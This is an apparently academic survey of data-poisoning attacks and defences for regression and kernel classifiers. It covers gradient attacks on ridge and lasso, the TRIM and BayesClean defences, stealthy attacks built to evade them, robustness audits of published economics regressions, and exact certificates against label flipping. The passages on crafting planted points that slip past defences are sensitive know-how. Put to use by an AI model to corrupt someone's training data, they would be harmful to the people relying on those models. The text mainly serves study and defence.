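The fast attack took a fraction of a second, while the gradient attack took about six minutes on the house data. The fast attack was usually weaker, although it beat the best gradient attack on the lasso loan model by 11 per cent. Neither attack depended much on having the exact training data. When the attacker prepared the points on a substitute sample, the error was mostly within about 30 per cent of the error with the exact data, though some results on the house data were further above or below it.

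For warfarin, the errors were converted into weekly doses. The median predicted dose before the attack was 30 mg. The next table shows how much the predictions changed when 20 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changed by at least | Lasso: dose changed by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
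| 10% | 460% | 359% |

With 8 per cent planted, the change was still 75 per cent for half of the patients. These doses are a model's predictions, not prescriptions. A change above 100 per cent means the dose has more than doubled or become negative, and a doctor would probably question many of those doses.

### Penalties with kinks

The gradient above assumes a smooth penalty. The L1 penalty has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and a small change in the data normally leaves a zero weight at zero. The correct derivative is therefore found by solving the linear system for only the features with non-zero weights. Jagielski and colleagues use the full least-squares matrix for the lasso, as if every weight could change. The errors they report are still valid because they come from retrained models, but a search with the correct derivative might have found more damaging attacks.

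At the moment when a weight leaves zero, there may be no derivative at all. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, propose a method for bilevel problems whose inner problem is convex but has kinks and possibly several solutions. A learner with an L1 or elastic-net penalty fits this description. They change the inner problem in two ways:

- They add a small squared penalty, which makes the solution unique.
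- They round the corners of the kinked function with a Moreau envelope, which turns |w| into a parabola near zero and straight lines further out.

The rounded problem has a computable gradient almost everywhere. Solla and Royset's algorithm combines gradients from several random nearby points, so it can handle kinks, and reduces the rounding as it runs. They prove that, under conditions on the inner problem near the solution, the algorithm approaches a stationary point of the original problem.

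This gives gradient attacks on the elastic net a sounder basis but, like other gradient attacks, it provides no upper bound on the damage. The formulation is also "optimistic", meaning that if several models fit the data equally well, it assumes the learner picks the one that is best for the outer problem, which here is the attacker's.

### Trimmed fitting

The defence is called TRIM. Suppose the training set has n honest and p planted points, and the defender knows n but not which points are honest. TRIM looks for the n points that a single model fits best:

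1. Fit the model to n points chosen at random.
2. Compute the residuals of all n + p points under this model, and keep the n points with the smallest.
3. Refit the model to the points kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training objective stops falling.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise the objective on the kept points, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure must stop. In the experiments it stopped within a few dozen rounds.

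For example, take a ridge regression with λ = 1, no intercept and four clean points, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The attacker plants (3, 9). If the random start leaves out (4, 4), the first fit has a weight of 1.71. The residuals are then 3.9 for the planted point and −2.8 for (4, 4), so TRIM drops the planted point and restores (4, 4). The new weight is 0.97, the same as without an attack, and the planted point's residual grows to 6.1. All five possible starts lead to this result.

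If the attacker plants (30, 0) instead and TRIM again starts without (4, 4), the fitted weight is 0.015, because the planted point has a leverage of 0.98 and pulls the line towards itself. The planted point's residual is only −0.5, while that of (4, 4) is 3.9, so TRIM keeps the planted point and stops. Three of the other starts end with the same fit, and only the start that leaves out the planted point recovers the clean model. With 117 planted points, a random start has practically no chance of leaving them all out.

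The correct subset has a much lower objective here, 0.48 compared with 6.9, so a defender who tried all five starts and kept the best result would have found it.

### What the guarantee covers

TRIM has a guarantee, but it applies to the best possible choice of weights and points, which the algorithm may not find. Call the weights in that choice ŵ, and let w* be the model trained on the honest data D. One possible choice is w* with all the honest points, so the objective at ŵ is at most J(w*; D). At most p of the n points kept are planted. At least n − p are therefore honest, and their losses can't exceed the whole objective:

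Σ over D′ of loss(ŵ) ≤ J(w*; D), for some set D′ of n − p honest points.

The average loss on D′ is then at most 1/(1 − p/n) times J(w*; D)/n. This factor is 1.33 at the highest poisoning rate tested, 25 planted points per 100 clean ones. The proof requires p < n and the correct value of n, but no assumptions about the data distribution or how the attacker chose the points.

The bound does not cover the honest points outside D′, which may be the ones that determine the slope. Suppose three honest points are at (0, 0) and one is at (1, 1), with λ = 1, so the clean weight is 0.5. The attacker adds (1, −0.9). Of all the sets of four points, the one without (1, 1) has the lowest objective, and fitting it gives a weight of −0.45. The three remaining honest points have no error, so the guarantee holds, but the slope has the wrong sign. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on D′ should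 be close to the error on all the honest data when p/n is small. That would be reasonable for a random subset, but here the subset is selected by the fit.

In experiments, TRIM did far better than the guarantee requires. With TRIM, the test error of ridge regression and the lasso was at most 1 per cent above the clean model's error. Older methods from robust statistics were unreliable. On the house data, the attack raised the error of ridge regression by a factor of 60. RANSAC, which fits random samples and rejects models with too many outliers, still left it at 4.7 times the clean error. Huber regression, whose loss grows only linearly for large residuals, had more than three times the error of the undefended model.

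TRIM had two advantages in this comparison. It was given the number of planted points, and the attacks were designed to harm an undefended model, with no attempt to keep residuals small.

### Tuning the penalty under attack

So far λ has been fixed, but a value that suits clean data may be too small for poisoned data. In the earlier ridge example with good points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and bad point (3, 9), cross-validation gave λ = 0 when it included the bad point's error and λ = 18 when it didn't.

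A larger penalty can undo an attack that makes the weights too large, but not one that makes them too small. If the bad point is (30, 0) instead, the weight is 5/(905 + λ), which is far too small even at λ = 0 and shrinks further as λ increases.

In 2015, Xiao and colleagues found that linear classifiers with L1, squared L2 or elastic-net penalties were very vulnerable to poisoning. They kept λ fixed regardless of how many poisoning points they added. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues objected that fixing λ overstates the attacker's power, because a learner who tunes λ would adjust it in response to the attack.

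*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner who has a small trusted validation set and chooses the regularisation strength λ to minimise the loss on it. The attacker can see this set but not alter it, and chooses planted points to maximise the same loss. The experiments used both L1 and squared penalties, but the models were logistic regressions and small neural networks that classify images, so the results are only indirect evidence about regression.

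Each task had 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and the attacker replaced up to 35 per cent of the training images. The attack optimises the planted images by differentiating backwards through a limited number of training steps, so it needs neither a Hessian nor a fully trained model. This let it adjust 350 images at a time, which for colour photographs meant more than a million pixel values.

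For logistic regression, they compared four ways of setting λ:

| Choice of λ | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Fixed at a very large value | Higher error, because the model underfits | Error rises moderately |
| Tuned on the trusted set | Low error | Error rises moderately |

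The tuned λ grew with the number of planted images and then levelled off. The two penalties gave similar protection, even though the L1 penalty does not generally make a model stable. The attack also changed which features had the largest weights, and a strong squared penalty preserved the original top features better than a strong L1 penalty.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that the validation set must be trusted because ordinary cross-validation takes its folds from the training data, so planted points appear in every fold and affect the choice of λ. They did not test cross-validation on poisoned data, but the ridge example shows how badly it can go wrong. A larger trusted set did not always help, since the attacker could see it too. On two of the three tasks, the tuned models had lower test error when the set was smaller.

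Some of the apparent protection may come from a weaker attack, because an attack that must anticipate the learner's tuning is harder to optimise. The comparison also leaves out the simplest use of the trusted images, training on them directly.

### Attacks that avoid large residuals

The same four researchers returned to regression in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026). They consider an attacker who wants planted points to look ordinary, because a defender who notices an attack may throw away the whole training set. They also allow for many planted points, because an attacker who can compromise one sensor, for example, can often compromise many from the same supplier with little extra effort.

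Their attacker maximises

κ × (validation error) − (1 − κ) × R,

where R measures the risk of detection and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At κ = 1 only the damage counts. To define R, they take the regression line fitted to clean data and shift it up and down by σ, the typical size of an honest residual. R is the planted points' mean squared error from the upper line multiplied by their mean squared error from the lower line. For a single point at a vertical distance d from the clean line, R is proportional to (d² − σ²)². It is zero when the point is exactly as far from the line as a typical honest point.

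The two parts of the objective can differ greatly in scale, so the attack divides each by a reference value. Without this step, the detection term dominated as soon as κ fell below 1, and the planted points abruptly went from being obvious outliers to lying among the clean data.

A simple example shows why such points defeat TRIM. Suppose every input is 1 and there is no penalty, so the model predicts the average response. Fifty honest responses are +1 and fifty are −1, so the clean prediction is 0. The attacker plants 25 more points at +1, identical to the honest ones there, and the undefended model now predicts 0.2. The points at −1 have the largest residuals, so TRIM drops 25 of them, all honest, and its prediction rises to 0.5. TRIM more than doubles the error caused by the attack, even when given the correct number of planted points.

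Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices in Boston and the energy use of appliances. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The researchers measured the percentage by which each defence lowered the test error compared with no defence, so a negative figure means that the defence raised the error.

With κ = 0.1, most of the defences did harm. The attack was weaker at lower κ, so a stealthy attacker gets past the defences but does less damage to an undefended model. Even with κ = 1, some defences helped only when the share of planted points was low, for example below 15 per cent, and did harm above that. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss planted points when their share reached about 24 per cent, probably because the poisoned model had by then moved so far towards them that it fitted them better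 than the clean points.

The other defences included SEVER, which removes points whose loss gradients are outliers, and Proda, which fits models to many random groups of points and keeps the one with the lowest error. Both followed the same pattern as TRIM in most cases. DUTI, which uses a trusted set to find the points that most affect validation error, generally did well but did poorly on the Boston data.

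Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. It rejects points whose responses lie too many standard deviations from the predicted mean. It doesn't require a trusted data set or knowledge of the number of planted points, and it uses the same cut-offs for every data set. It was competitive with the other defences against conspicuous attacks with few planted points, and better than most of them when the planted share exceeded roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

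Part of this advantage may come from rejecting fewer unpoisoned points. In the example with responses of +1 and −1, the standard deviation is about 1 and no point is more than 1.2 from the mean. With any cut-off above 1.3 standard deviations, BayesClean would remove nothing and predict 0.2. This is better than TRIM's 0.5 but the same as the prediction with no defence.

BayesClean is also weak against poisoned points with unusual inputs. Its predictive variance at a training point is the noise variance times 1 + h_i, where h_i is the point's leverage. A high-leverage point therefore gets a wider band, even though its residual tends to be smaller. The planted point (30, 0) would pass easily. The experiments do not test an attacker who knows about BayesClean and exploits this weakness.

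## How few observations can overturn a least-squares result

A published regression can depend on a handful of observations even if nobody has tampered with the data. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask how many observations one would have to remove to overturn a study's conclusion. In economics, the conclusion often depends on the sign of a single weight (or coefficient, as economists call it), such as the estimated effect of access to loans on household profits. Surveys always miss some people, and policymakers apply the results to populations that differ from the sample. If removing 0.1 per cent of the sample reverses the sign, a small difference between the sample and the population could reverse it too.

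Most of the studies below use ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with λ = 0. Removing each possible subset of observations in turn and refitting the model would take too long. A data set of 400 observations has more than a billion subsets of four, and at one second per regression, testing them all would take over 33 years.

### Ranking observations by influence

Let w₁ be the weight of interest, and suppose it is positive. With λ = 0, H = XᵀX, and the influence function estimates that deleting observation i lowers w₁ by

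s_i = (H⁻¹x_i)₁ r_i,

the first entry of H⁻¹x_i times the residual. A single fit gives all n scores. Broderick and colleagues sort them, add up the largest until the total exceeds w₁, and refit the model without those observations to check that the sign has changed. The same method can test whether a result stays statistically significant.

A study of small loans in Mexico covered 16,561 households. It estimated that access to loans lowered business profits by 4.55 dollars a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a rise of 0.40 dollars, almost exactly as predicted from that household's influence score. The standard error also fell to 3.19, so the household's profit must have been extreme. Removing 15 households gave a statistically significant rise of 7.03 dollars. However, the original estimate was already statistically indistinguishable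 from zero, so its sign was weak evidence about the effect of the loans.

The Oregon Medicaid study is a stronger example because its results were statistically significant. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Among about 23,400 survey respondents, winning raised the share who did not report poor health by 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Removing 156 respondents (0.67 per cent) reversed the sign of the estimate, and removing 224 (0.96 per cent) produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

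Broderick and colleagues show that removing a few observations can overturn a least-squares result even without outliers or a wrong model. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1 per cent of n observations shifts the estimate by about 0.027√n standard errors. The shift grows with n because more data shrink the standard error but not the effect of removing a fixed share. It is 0.8 standard errors for 1,000 observations, 2.7 for 10,000 and 8.4 for 100,000. An estimate usually counts as significant at about two standard errors, so in a large study a significant estimate can change sign when the most influential 1 per cent of observations are removed.

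Some results are much harder to overturn. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues had to remove 6.6 per cent of the observations to reverse the estimated effect on poor households in the last period.

### What a search can prove

If refitting without a particular set of 156 observations reverses the sign of a coefficient, then removing 156 observations is enough, however that set was found. A smaller set may also be enough, and a search that fails to find one does not prove that none exists.

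Researchers have sometimes treated the number of observations found by influence ranking as the minimum needed to overturn a result. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) discuss a study of incarceration in the American South with 504 observations and 48 features. The original researchers used influence ranking and reported that reversing their result would require removing at least 19 per cent of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6 per cent.

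### Points that mask each other

As in logistic regression, adding up influence scores ignores the change in H. The error can be very large when similar points mask each other, so that deleting any one of them alone has little effect. For example, a regression with one feature and no intercept, fitted to two points at (1, 5), two at (1, −6) and two at (10, 10), has a weight of 198/204 = 0.97. Without the two points at (10, 10), the weight is −0.5.

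| Deleted points | Estimated fall in w | Actual fall in w |
|---|---|---|
| One at (1, 5) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| One at (10, 10) | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Both at (1, 5) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Both at (10, 10) | 0.029 | 1.471 |

Each distant point has a small residual because its twin keeps the line close to both. The influence ranking therefore puts the points at (1, 5) first. Deleting a point at (1, −6) would raise the weight, so only four points have positive scores. Their scores add up to 0.07, far less than 0.97, so the method would report that no set of removals reverses the sign.

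A better search removes one point at a time. At each step, it uses the exact one-point deletion formula to find the point whose removal lowers the weight most, then removes that point and refits the model. Here it first removes one of the two points at (10, 10). The leverage of the other rises from 0.49 to 0.96, and removing it next reverses the sign of the weight.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, compared this procedure with influence ranking and several other methods on synthetic and real data. They tested whether each method could detect that removing less than 1 per cent of the observations would reverse a sign. Only one-at-a-time removal passed every test.

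The procedure can still miss the smallest set of points whose removal reverses the sign. If the labels 5 and −6 in the example become 9 and −10, removing the two distant points still reverses the sign, but the procedure now starts by removing a point at (1, 9) and needs three removals instead of two.

### Audits that can prove robustness

Proving that a result is robust requires a lower bound on the number of removals. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, allow the auditor to keep a fraction ω_i of each observation, between 0 and 1. They look for the smallest total removal, Σ(1 − ω_i), for which some w with w₁ = 0 satisfies the stationarity condition

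Σ ω_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i = 0.

Allowing fractions can only reduce the number needed, so a lower bound for this version also holds for whole observations.

The condition is hard to solve because it multiplies two sets of unknowns, ω and w. With w fixed, it is linear in ω, and a linear program can find the best fractions. One of Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithms does this for many candidate values of w to get an upper bound on the minimum, and another gives a lower bound. The running time grows exponentially with the number of features. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact algorithm can avoid this exponential growth for every data set.

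In practice, their methods gave useful bounds for regressions with up to three features. They predicted Boston house prices from every pair of features in a data set, and for most pairs the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. Some conclusions would survive removing half the data, but others were fragile even though a greedy search had suggested they were stable.

Freund and Hopkins gave the same stationarity condition to a commercial solver, which bounds the answer in the same way as the search for an upper limit on logistic poisoning. The upper and lower bounds were less than 1 per cent apart for 94 per cent of the Boston regressions, compared with only 8 per cent for Moitra and Rohatgi's methods. However, the solver gave no useful lower bound on most economic data with more than two or three features. A method based on eigenvalues did better on artificial data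 with four features, proving that at least 10 per cent of the observations had to be removed, but it did not improve the bounds on any real data.

Freund and Hopkins also solve one common case exactly, for any number of observations. If the only feature is whether someone received a treatment, and the model has an intercept, the weight is the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups. To lower it, one removes the highest outcomes among the treated and the lowest among the untreated. There are only k + 1 ways to divide k removals between the groups. This method gave the exact minimum for the Mexican loan study and six similar ones.

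Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made lower bounds practical for hundreds of features. They bound the largest change in a chosen weight that any k removals can cause. For a removed set T, let H_T be the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over T, and H₋T = H − H_T. The exact change in the weights is

−H₋T⁻¹ Σ r_i x_i = −H⁻¹ Σ r_i x_i − H⁻¹H_T H₋T⁻¹ Σ r_i x_i,

with each sum over T. The first term on the right is the summed influence estimate, and sorting the scores gives its largest possible value for any k points. The second term is the part that influence ranking omits. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound it by limiting how long certain sums of vectors over any k points can be. The result holds for every data set, although it may be loose.

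Economic data often include an indicator for each category, such as each country. Removing every observation from one country makes H₋T singular, and the general bound becomes very weak. A second version of the algorithm treats these indicators separately and can handle about 30,000 observations and 1,000 features on a single processor core.

They tested it on 14 regressions from three published studies. One of these, Nightlights, compares official economic growth with satellite images of lights at night to test whether autocracies overstate their growth. It has 3,895 observations and 209 features. Reversing its conclusion requires removing at least 29 observations, and removing them one at a time found a set of 110 that is enough. For the Oregon result on poor health, the figures are 40 and 149. These certified lower bounds show that removing a few observations cannot reverse either conclusion,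 but they leave the true minimum uncertain by a factor of almost four.

### Heavy tails and correlated observations

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, attribute much of the reported fragility to particular properties of the data. They prove that least squares is robust to removing any k of the n observations if k is much smaller than n, provided that the observations are independent draws from a light-tailed distribution (one in which extreme values are very rare) and no feature is nearly a linear combination of the others. Under these conditions, the removal changes a single weight by at most order (k/n) log(en/k).

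This is consistent with the calculation by Broderick and colleagues. If k is a fixed share of n, such as 1 per cent, the possible change does not vanish as n grows, as Azar and colleagues also prove. A small enough effect can therefore be fragile even in ideal data. The disagreement is over what made the published results fragile.

The cash-transfer study measured the consumption of poor households in Mexican villages that received money and of their non-poor neighbours. The analysis excluded households that consumed more than 10,000 pesos. Broderick and colleagues found that the results for the non-poor were still fragile and concluded that trimming outliers does not guarantee robustness. But the trimming was very mild. According to Azar and colleagues' figures, non-poor households consumed about 220 pesos on average, with a standard deviation of at most 273, so the cut-off was more than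 35 standard deviations above the mean. In each of the six regressions, the observations chosen for removal included a household 13 to 33 standard deviations above the mean.

Azar and colleagues refitted these models with the Huber loss, which limits the effect of large residuals, and repeated the one-at-a-time search. The table also gives Rubinstein and Hopkins's certified minimum for least squares.

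| Regression | Observations | Certified minimum, least squares | Removals found, least squares | Removals found, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-poor, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-poor, period 9 | 3,769 | 17 | 21 | 124 |
| Non-poor, period 10 | 4,191 | 20 | 26 | 162 |
| Poor, period 8 | 10,781 | 119 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor, period 9 | 9,489 | 126 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor, period 10 | 10,368 | 178 | 555 | 1,145 |
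| Nightlights | 3,895 | 29 | 110 | 170 |

In five of the six cash-transfer regressions, the search had to remove two to six times as many observations to reverse the sign with the Huber loss as with least squares. The exception, the non-poor in period 8, had no statistically significant effect before any removals. This supports the heavy-tail explanation, but the Huber counts are only upper bounds, because no certificate rules out a smaller set that would reverse the sign.

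The Huber loss also changed the estimates. For the non-poor, the estimated effect fell from 23.2 to 11.2 pesos in period 9 and from 21.1 to 13.4 in period 10. Azar and colleagues consider the two sets of estimates close, but this is hard to accept for the non-poor. The Huber loss limits the influence of households with very high consumption, so the estimates reflect typical households more. Someone who wants to know the effect on average consumption can't ignore the high-consumption households, and that average still depends on a few of them.

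The problem in Nightlights is that the observations are correlated. Each observation is one country in one year, and the removals are concentrated in a few countries and in the earliest and latest years, so the 110 observations are far from independent. Removing whole countries would be a more natural test.

Azar and colleagues did not examine the Oregon study, and heavy-tailed outcomes can't explain its fragility, because its outcomes are yes-or-no answers or numbers of days out of 30 and so can't be extreme. The survey weights may give some respondents unusual influence, but the explanation given by Broderick and colleagues fits this study better: the effect is small relative to the noise. They advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations.

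### What a ridge penalty would change

Azar and colleagues leave ridge regression to future work, but the simplest case has a clear answer. With one feature and no intercept, the ridge weight is

w = Σ x_i y_i/(Σ x_i² + λ).

The penalty appears only in the denominator, so it can't change the sign of the estimate. The smallest number of removals that reverses the sign is therefore the same for every λ. This also holds with an unpenalised intercept, once the feature and the labels are centred. In the Mexican loan study, removing one household would reverse the sign however large the penalty.

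A penalty can make masked points easier to find. In the six-point example, setting λ = 1,000 lowers the weight from 0.97 to 0.16. The line no longer fits the two points at (10, 10) closely, so their residuals grow from 0.3 to 8.4 and they now have the largest influence scores. Removing both points still takes the weight just below zero, to −0.002. Their scores add up to 0.139, which is much closer to the actual fall of 0.166 than it was without the penalty.

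With several features, a penalty can change the sign of a weight and the number of removals needed to reverse it. The penalty also keeps H invertible when a removal leaves a category with no observations. But as λ grows, the weights approach Xᵀy/λ, so the sign of each weight depends only on how its own feature varies with the labels, and the regression no longer adjusts for the other features. Nightlights relies on adjusting for country and year. A heavy penalty on all the weights would weaken that adjustment, so the result could look sturdier only because the regression was estimating something different.

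## Certificates against flipped labels

The audits of published regressions count how many observations someone would have to remove to reverse a result. A similar count for a classifier is how many training labels would have to change before a given prediction does. A certificate guarantees that the prediction will stay the same if up to a given number of labels are flipped. It is exact if some attack with one more flip would change the prediction.

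The earlier limits on the effect of a single change give a rough certificate. In a support vector machine with an RBF kernel and no intercept, flipping one label changes the score at any input by at most 2C. With C = 0.1, a score of 0.9 therefore stays positive after any four flips. With C = 1, the same score has no guarantee, because one flip might change it by 2. The bound is loose because it ignores how the other coefficients readjust.

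This readjustment also makes it hard to find the most damaging flips. In the earlier four-point example, the products y·x are 4, 2, 0.4 and −0.2, C is 1 and the trained weight is 0.5. The points contribute 0, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2 to the weight. An attacker who flipped the point with the largest contribution, the one at 0.4, would leave the weight at 0.5. Flipping the point at 4, which contributes nothing, changes the weight to −0.25 and reverses every prediction. An exact certificate therefore has to account for retraining on every permitted set of labels.

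### Training as a set of linear constraints

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, do this for support vector machines without an intercept. Their method, LabelCert, works with any kernel, including the ordinary inner product. Let ỹ_i be the labels after the attack, of which at most k differ from the original y_i, and write K_ij for K(x_i, x_j). If p is the clean model's score on a test point t, the attacker solves

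minimise sign(p) × Σ α_i ỹ_i K_ti

over the labels ỹ_i and the α_i, where the α_i must be a solution of training on those labels. If the minimum is positive, no attack with k flips changes the prediction. If it is negative, the solution includes a set of flips that does. (LabelCert counts a score of exactly zero as a changed prediction.)

This is a bilevel problem, and the first step is to replace training by its KKT conditions. Write m_i = ỹ_i Σ_j ỹ_j α_j K_ij for the margin of training point i. The conditions are

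m_i − 1 = u_i − v_i, with u_i ≥ 0, v_i ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C,

u_i α_i = 0 and v_i (C − α_i) = 0.

Here u_i is how far the margin exceeds 1, and v_i is how far it falls short of 1. The last line contains the rules for reserve points (α_i = 0) and error points (α_i = C). This replacement is exact because training is a convex problem.

The second step removes the products of unknowns. A solver can't treat α_i ỹ_i as linear, but ỹ_i has only two possible values. LabelCert introduces a new variable z_i for the product and requires

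−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − ỹ_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + ỹ_i) − α_i.

If ỹ_i = 1, the second condition makes z_i at least α_i and the first makes it at most α_i, so z_i = α_i. If ỹ_i = −1, the same reasoning gives z_i = −α_i. The margin still contains the products ỹ_i z_j, but these also multiply a label by a bounded number, so the same method works for them.

The third step handles the either-or conditions. To express u_i α_i = 0, LabelCert adds a binary variable s_i, which is 0 or 1, and requires

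u_i ≤ M s_i and α_i ≤ C(1 − s_i).

When s_i = 0, the first inequality makes u_i zero, and when s_i = 1, the second makes α_i zero. A second binary variable does the same for v_i. The constant M must be large enough not to rule out any valid model. No margin exceeds C Σ_j |K_ij| in absolute value, so M = C Σ_j |K_ij| − 1 is enough for u_i, and the corresponding constant for v_i is C Σ_j |K_ij| + 1.

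Finally, a third binary variable for each point restricts its label to +1 or −1, and the constraint Σ(1 − y_i ỹ_i) ≤ 2k limits the number of flips to k. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Every step is exact, so the program's minimum is the attacker's true minimum. Several sets of α_i may solve the same training problem, but they all give the same score because J has only one minimum.

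The regression audits and the attacks on logistic regression led to products of two continuous unknowns, which a solver can only bound. Here one factor in every product is a label, which takes only two values, so the products can be written exactly in linear form. The program has three binary variables for each training point, so it can still take exponentially long to solve.

### Very wide neural networks

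Sabanayagam and colleagues apply LabelCert to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, this kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over random initial parameters. When the layers are infinitely wide, the kernel describes the whole course of training. A network trained with the hinge loss and a squared penalty on its last layer makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel and no intercept. With the squared loss, it matches kernel ridge regression. A certificate for the kernel model is therefore also a certificate for the infinitely wide network. If the narrowest layer has a finite width W, the network's outputs differ from the kernel model's by at most a constant times ln(W)/√W, with a probability that approaches 1 as W grows. Nobody has worked out the constants, so one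 can't check whether a given network is wide enough for its certificate to hold. A more detailed bound in the same paper is inversely proportional to C, so it is weaker when C is small.

### One prediction or the whole test set

An attacker who wants to change one prediction can choose flips to suit that prediction alone, but one who wants to lower overall accuracy has to choose a single set of flips for all the test points. Suppose flipping label A changes only the first of two test predictions, and flipping label B changes only the second. With a budget of one flip, neither prediction can be certified on its own, but no attack can change both.

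LabelCert's collective version adds a binary variable for each test point, equal to 1 if its prediction changes, and maximises the sum of these variables. This maximum is the largest number of predictions that a single attack can change, but it doesn't identify any particular prediction as safe.

Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two versions on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, from their features and links. Most of their tasks had two classes and only 20 labelled nodes. The table gives the collective results for the graph convolutional network, a standard design, on two citation networks and a network of political blogs. Each entry is the average share of 50 test predictions that survive the worst attack.

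| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 21.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

With four flipped labels on Cora-ML, the certificates for single predictions covered no test node for any of the graph networks tested. So an attacker could change any single prediction, but no attack on the convolutional network could change more than about 56 per cent of the predictions at once.

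On Cora-ML and the blogs, the share hardly falls between three and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus on several data sets and could not explain them. A few flips may be enough to push nearly every node into one class. The nodes already in that class would stay unchanged, and changing them would require flips in the other direction. This explanation is a guess, though a plateau a little below one half fits it.

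The most robust design varied between data sets. Making the convolutional network linear raised the share of predictions that survived two flips from 42.4 to 89.6 per cent on the blogs, but only from 50.0 to 50.4 per cent on Citeseer. Sabanayagam and colleagues also report that the most robust design for single predictions may not be the most robust collectively. In their example, Cora-ML with two flips, the linear network came first collectively with 63.2 per cent, compared with 62.4 for a design called APPNP. That gap is two of the 250 predictions in their five runs, so it is weak evidence for a real difference.

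A certificate for one prediction took seconds to minutes, while the collective program took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues consider it infeasible to try every set of flips beyond one or two, but that seems too pessimistic for these tasks. There are 60,460 ways to flip up to six of 20 labels, and trying them all would take a minute if training on 20 points takes a millisecond. With 40 labels and up to 12 flips, it would take more than three months, so the integer program has a clearer advantage there.

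With more than two classes, LabelCert trains one classifier per class and predicts the class with the highest score. On the full Citeseer data, with six classes and 120 labels, the convolutional network correctly classified 66 per cent of test nodes. It was both correct and certified against one flip on 10.7 per cent, and no nodes were certified against two. On the full Cora-ML data, the exact program did not finish in a reasonable time. A faster version lets the attacker choose different flips for each class's classifier, which can only make the attack look stronger. On Citeseer, the faster version's results were within a percentage point of the exact ones.

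### When every coefficient equals C

Most of the difficulty comes from the α_i, which change when the labels change. In Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, the method ScaLabelCert avoids this by making C so small that the α_i can't change. The condition is that every row of the kernel matrix satisfies

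Σ_j |K_ij| ≤ 1/C.

Every α_i then equals C, whatever the labels. To prove it, set every α_i to C. The margin of point i is y_i Σ_j C y_j K_ij, which is at most C Σ_j |K_ij| and so at most 1. A point with a margin below 1 must have α_i = C, and a point with a margin of exactly 1 may have it. The KKT conditions therefore hold at every point, which makes this the trained model. (If some margins are exactly 1, other values of α_i might solve the training problem too, but they would give the same scores.)

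In LabelCert's terms, the constant M for u_i is never positive, so there are no reserve points under any labelling. The proof requires a model without an intercept. With an unpenalised intercept, the α_i y_i must sum to zero, which is impossible if every α_i equals C and the two classes have different sizes.

The score on a test point is now C Σ y_i K_ti, and since C is positive it doesn't affect the sign. Define the contribution of training point i as

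a_i = sign(p) y_i K_ti,

so that the contributions add up to a positive total S. Flipping label i turns a_i into −a_i and lowers the total by 2a_i, regardless of the other labels. The attacker needs a set of points whose contributions add up to more than S/2. No set of k points can have a larger sum than the k largest contributions, so the best attack flips the labels in order of contribution, largest first, until the sign changes. Sorting n contributions takes on the order of n log n operations.

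For example, if the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, they add up to 9. Flipping the first label leaves 9 − 8 = 1, and also flipping the second leaves 1 − 6 = −5. No single flip changes the sign of the prediction, but these two together do, so the exact certificate is one flip.

This greedy search failed in the four-point example because the coefficients depended on the labels. The largest row sum in that example is 4 × (4 + 2 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 26.4, so the theorem applies if C is at most about 0.038. With C that small, the points' terms are C times 4, 2, 0.4 and −0.2, and the greedy search correctly flips the point at 4 first.

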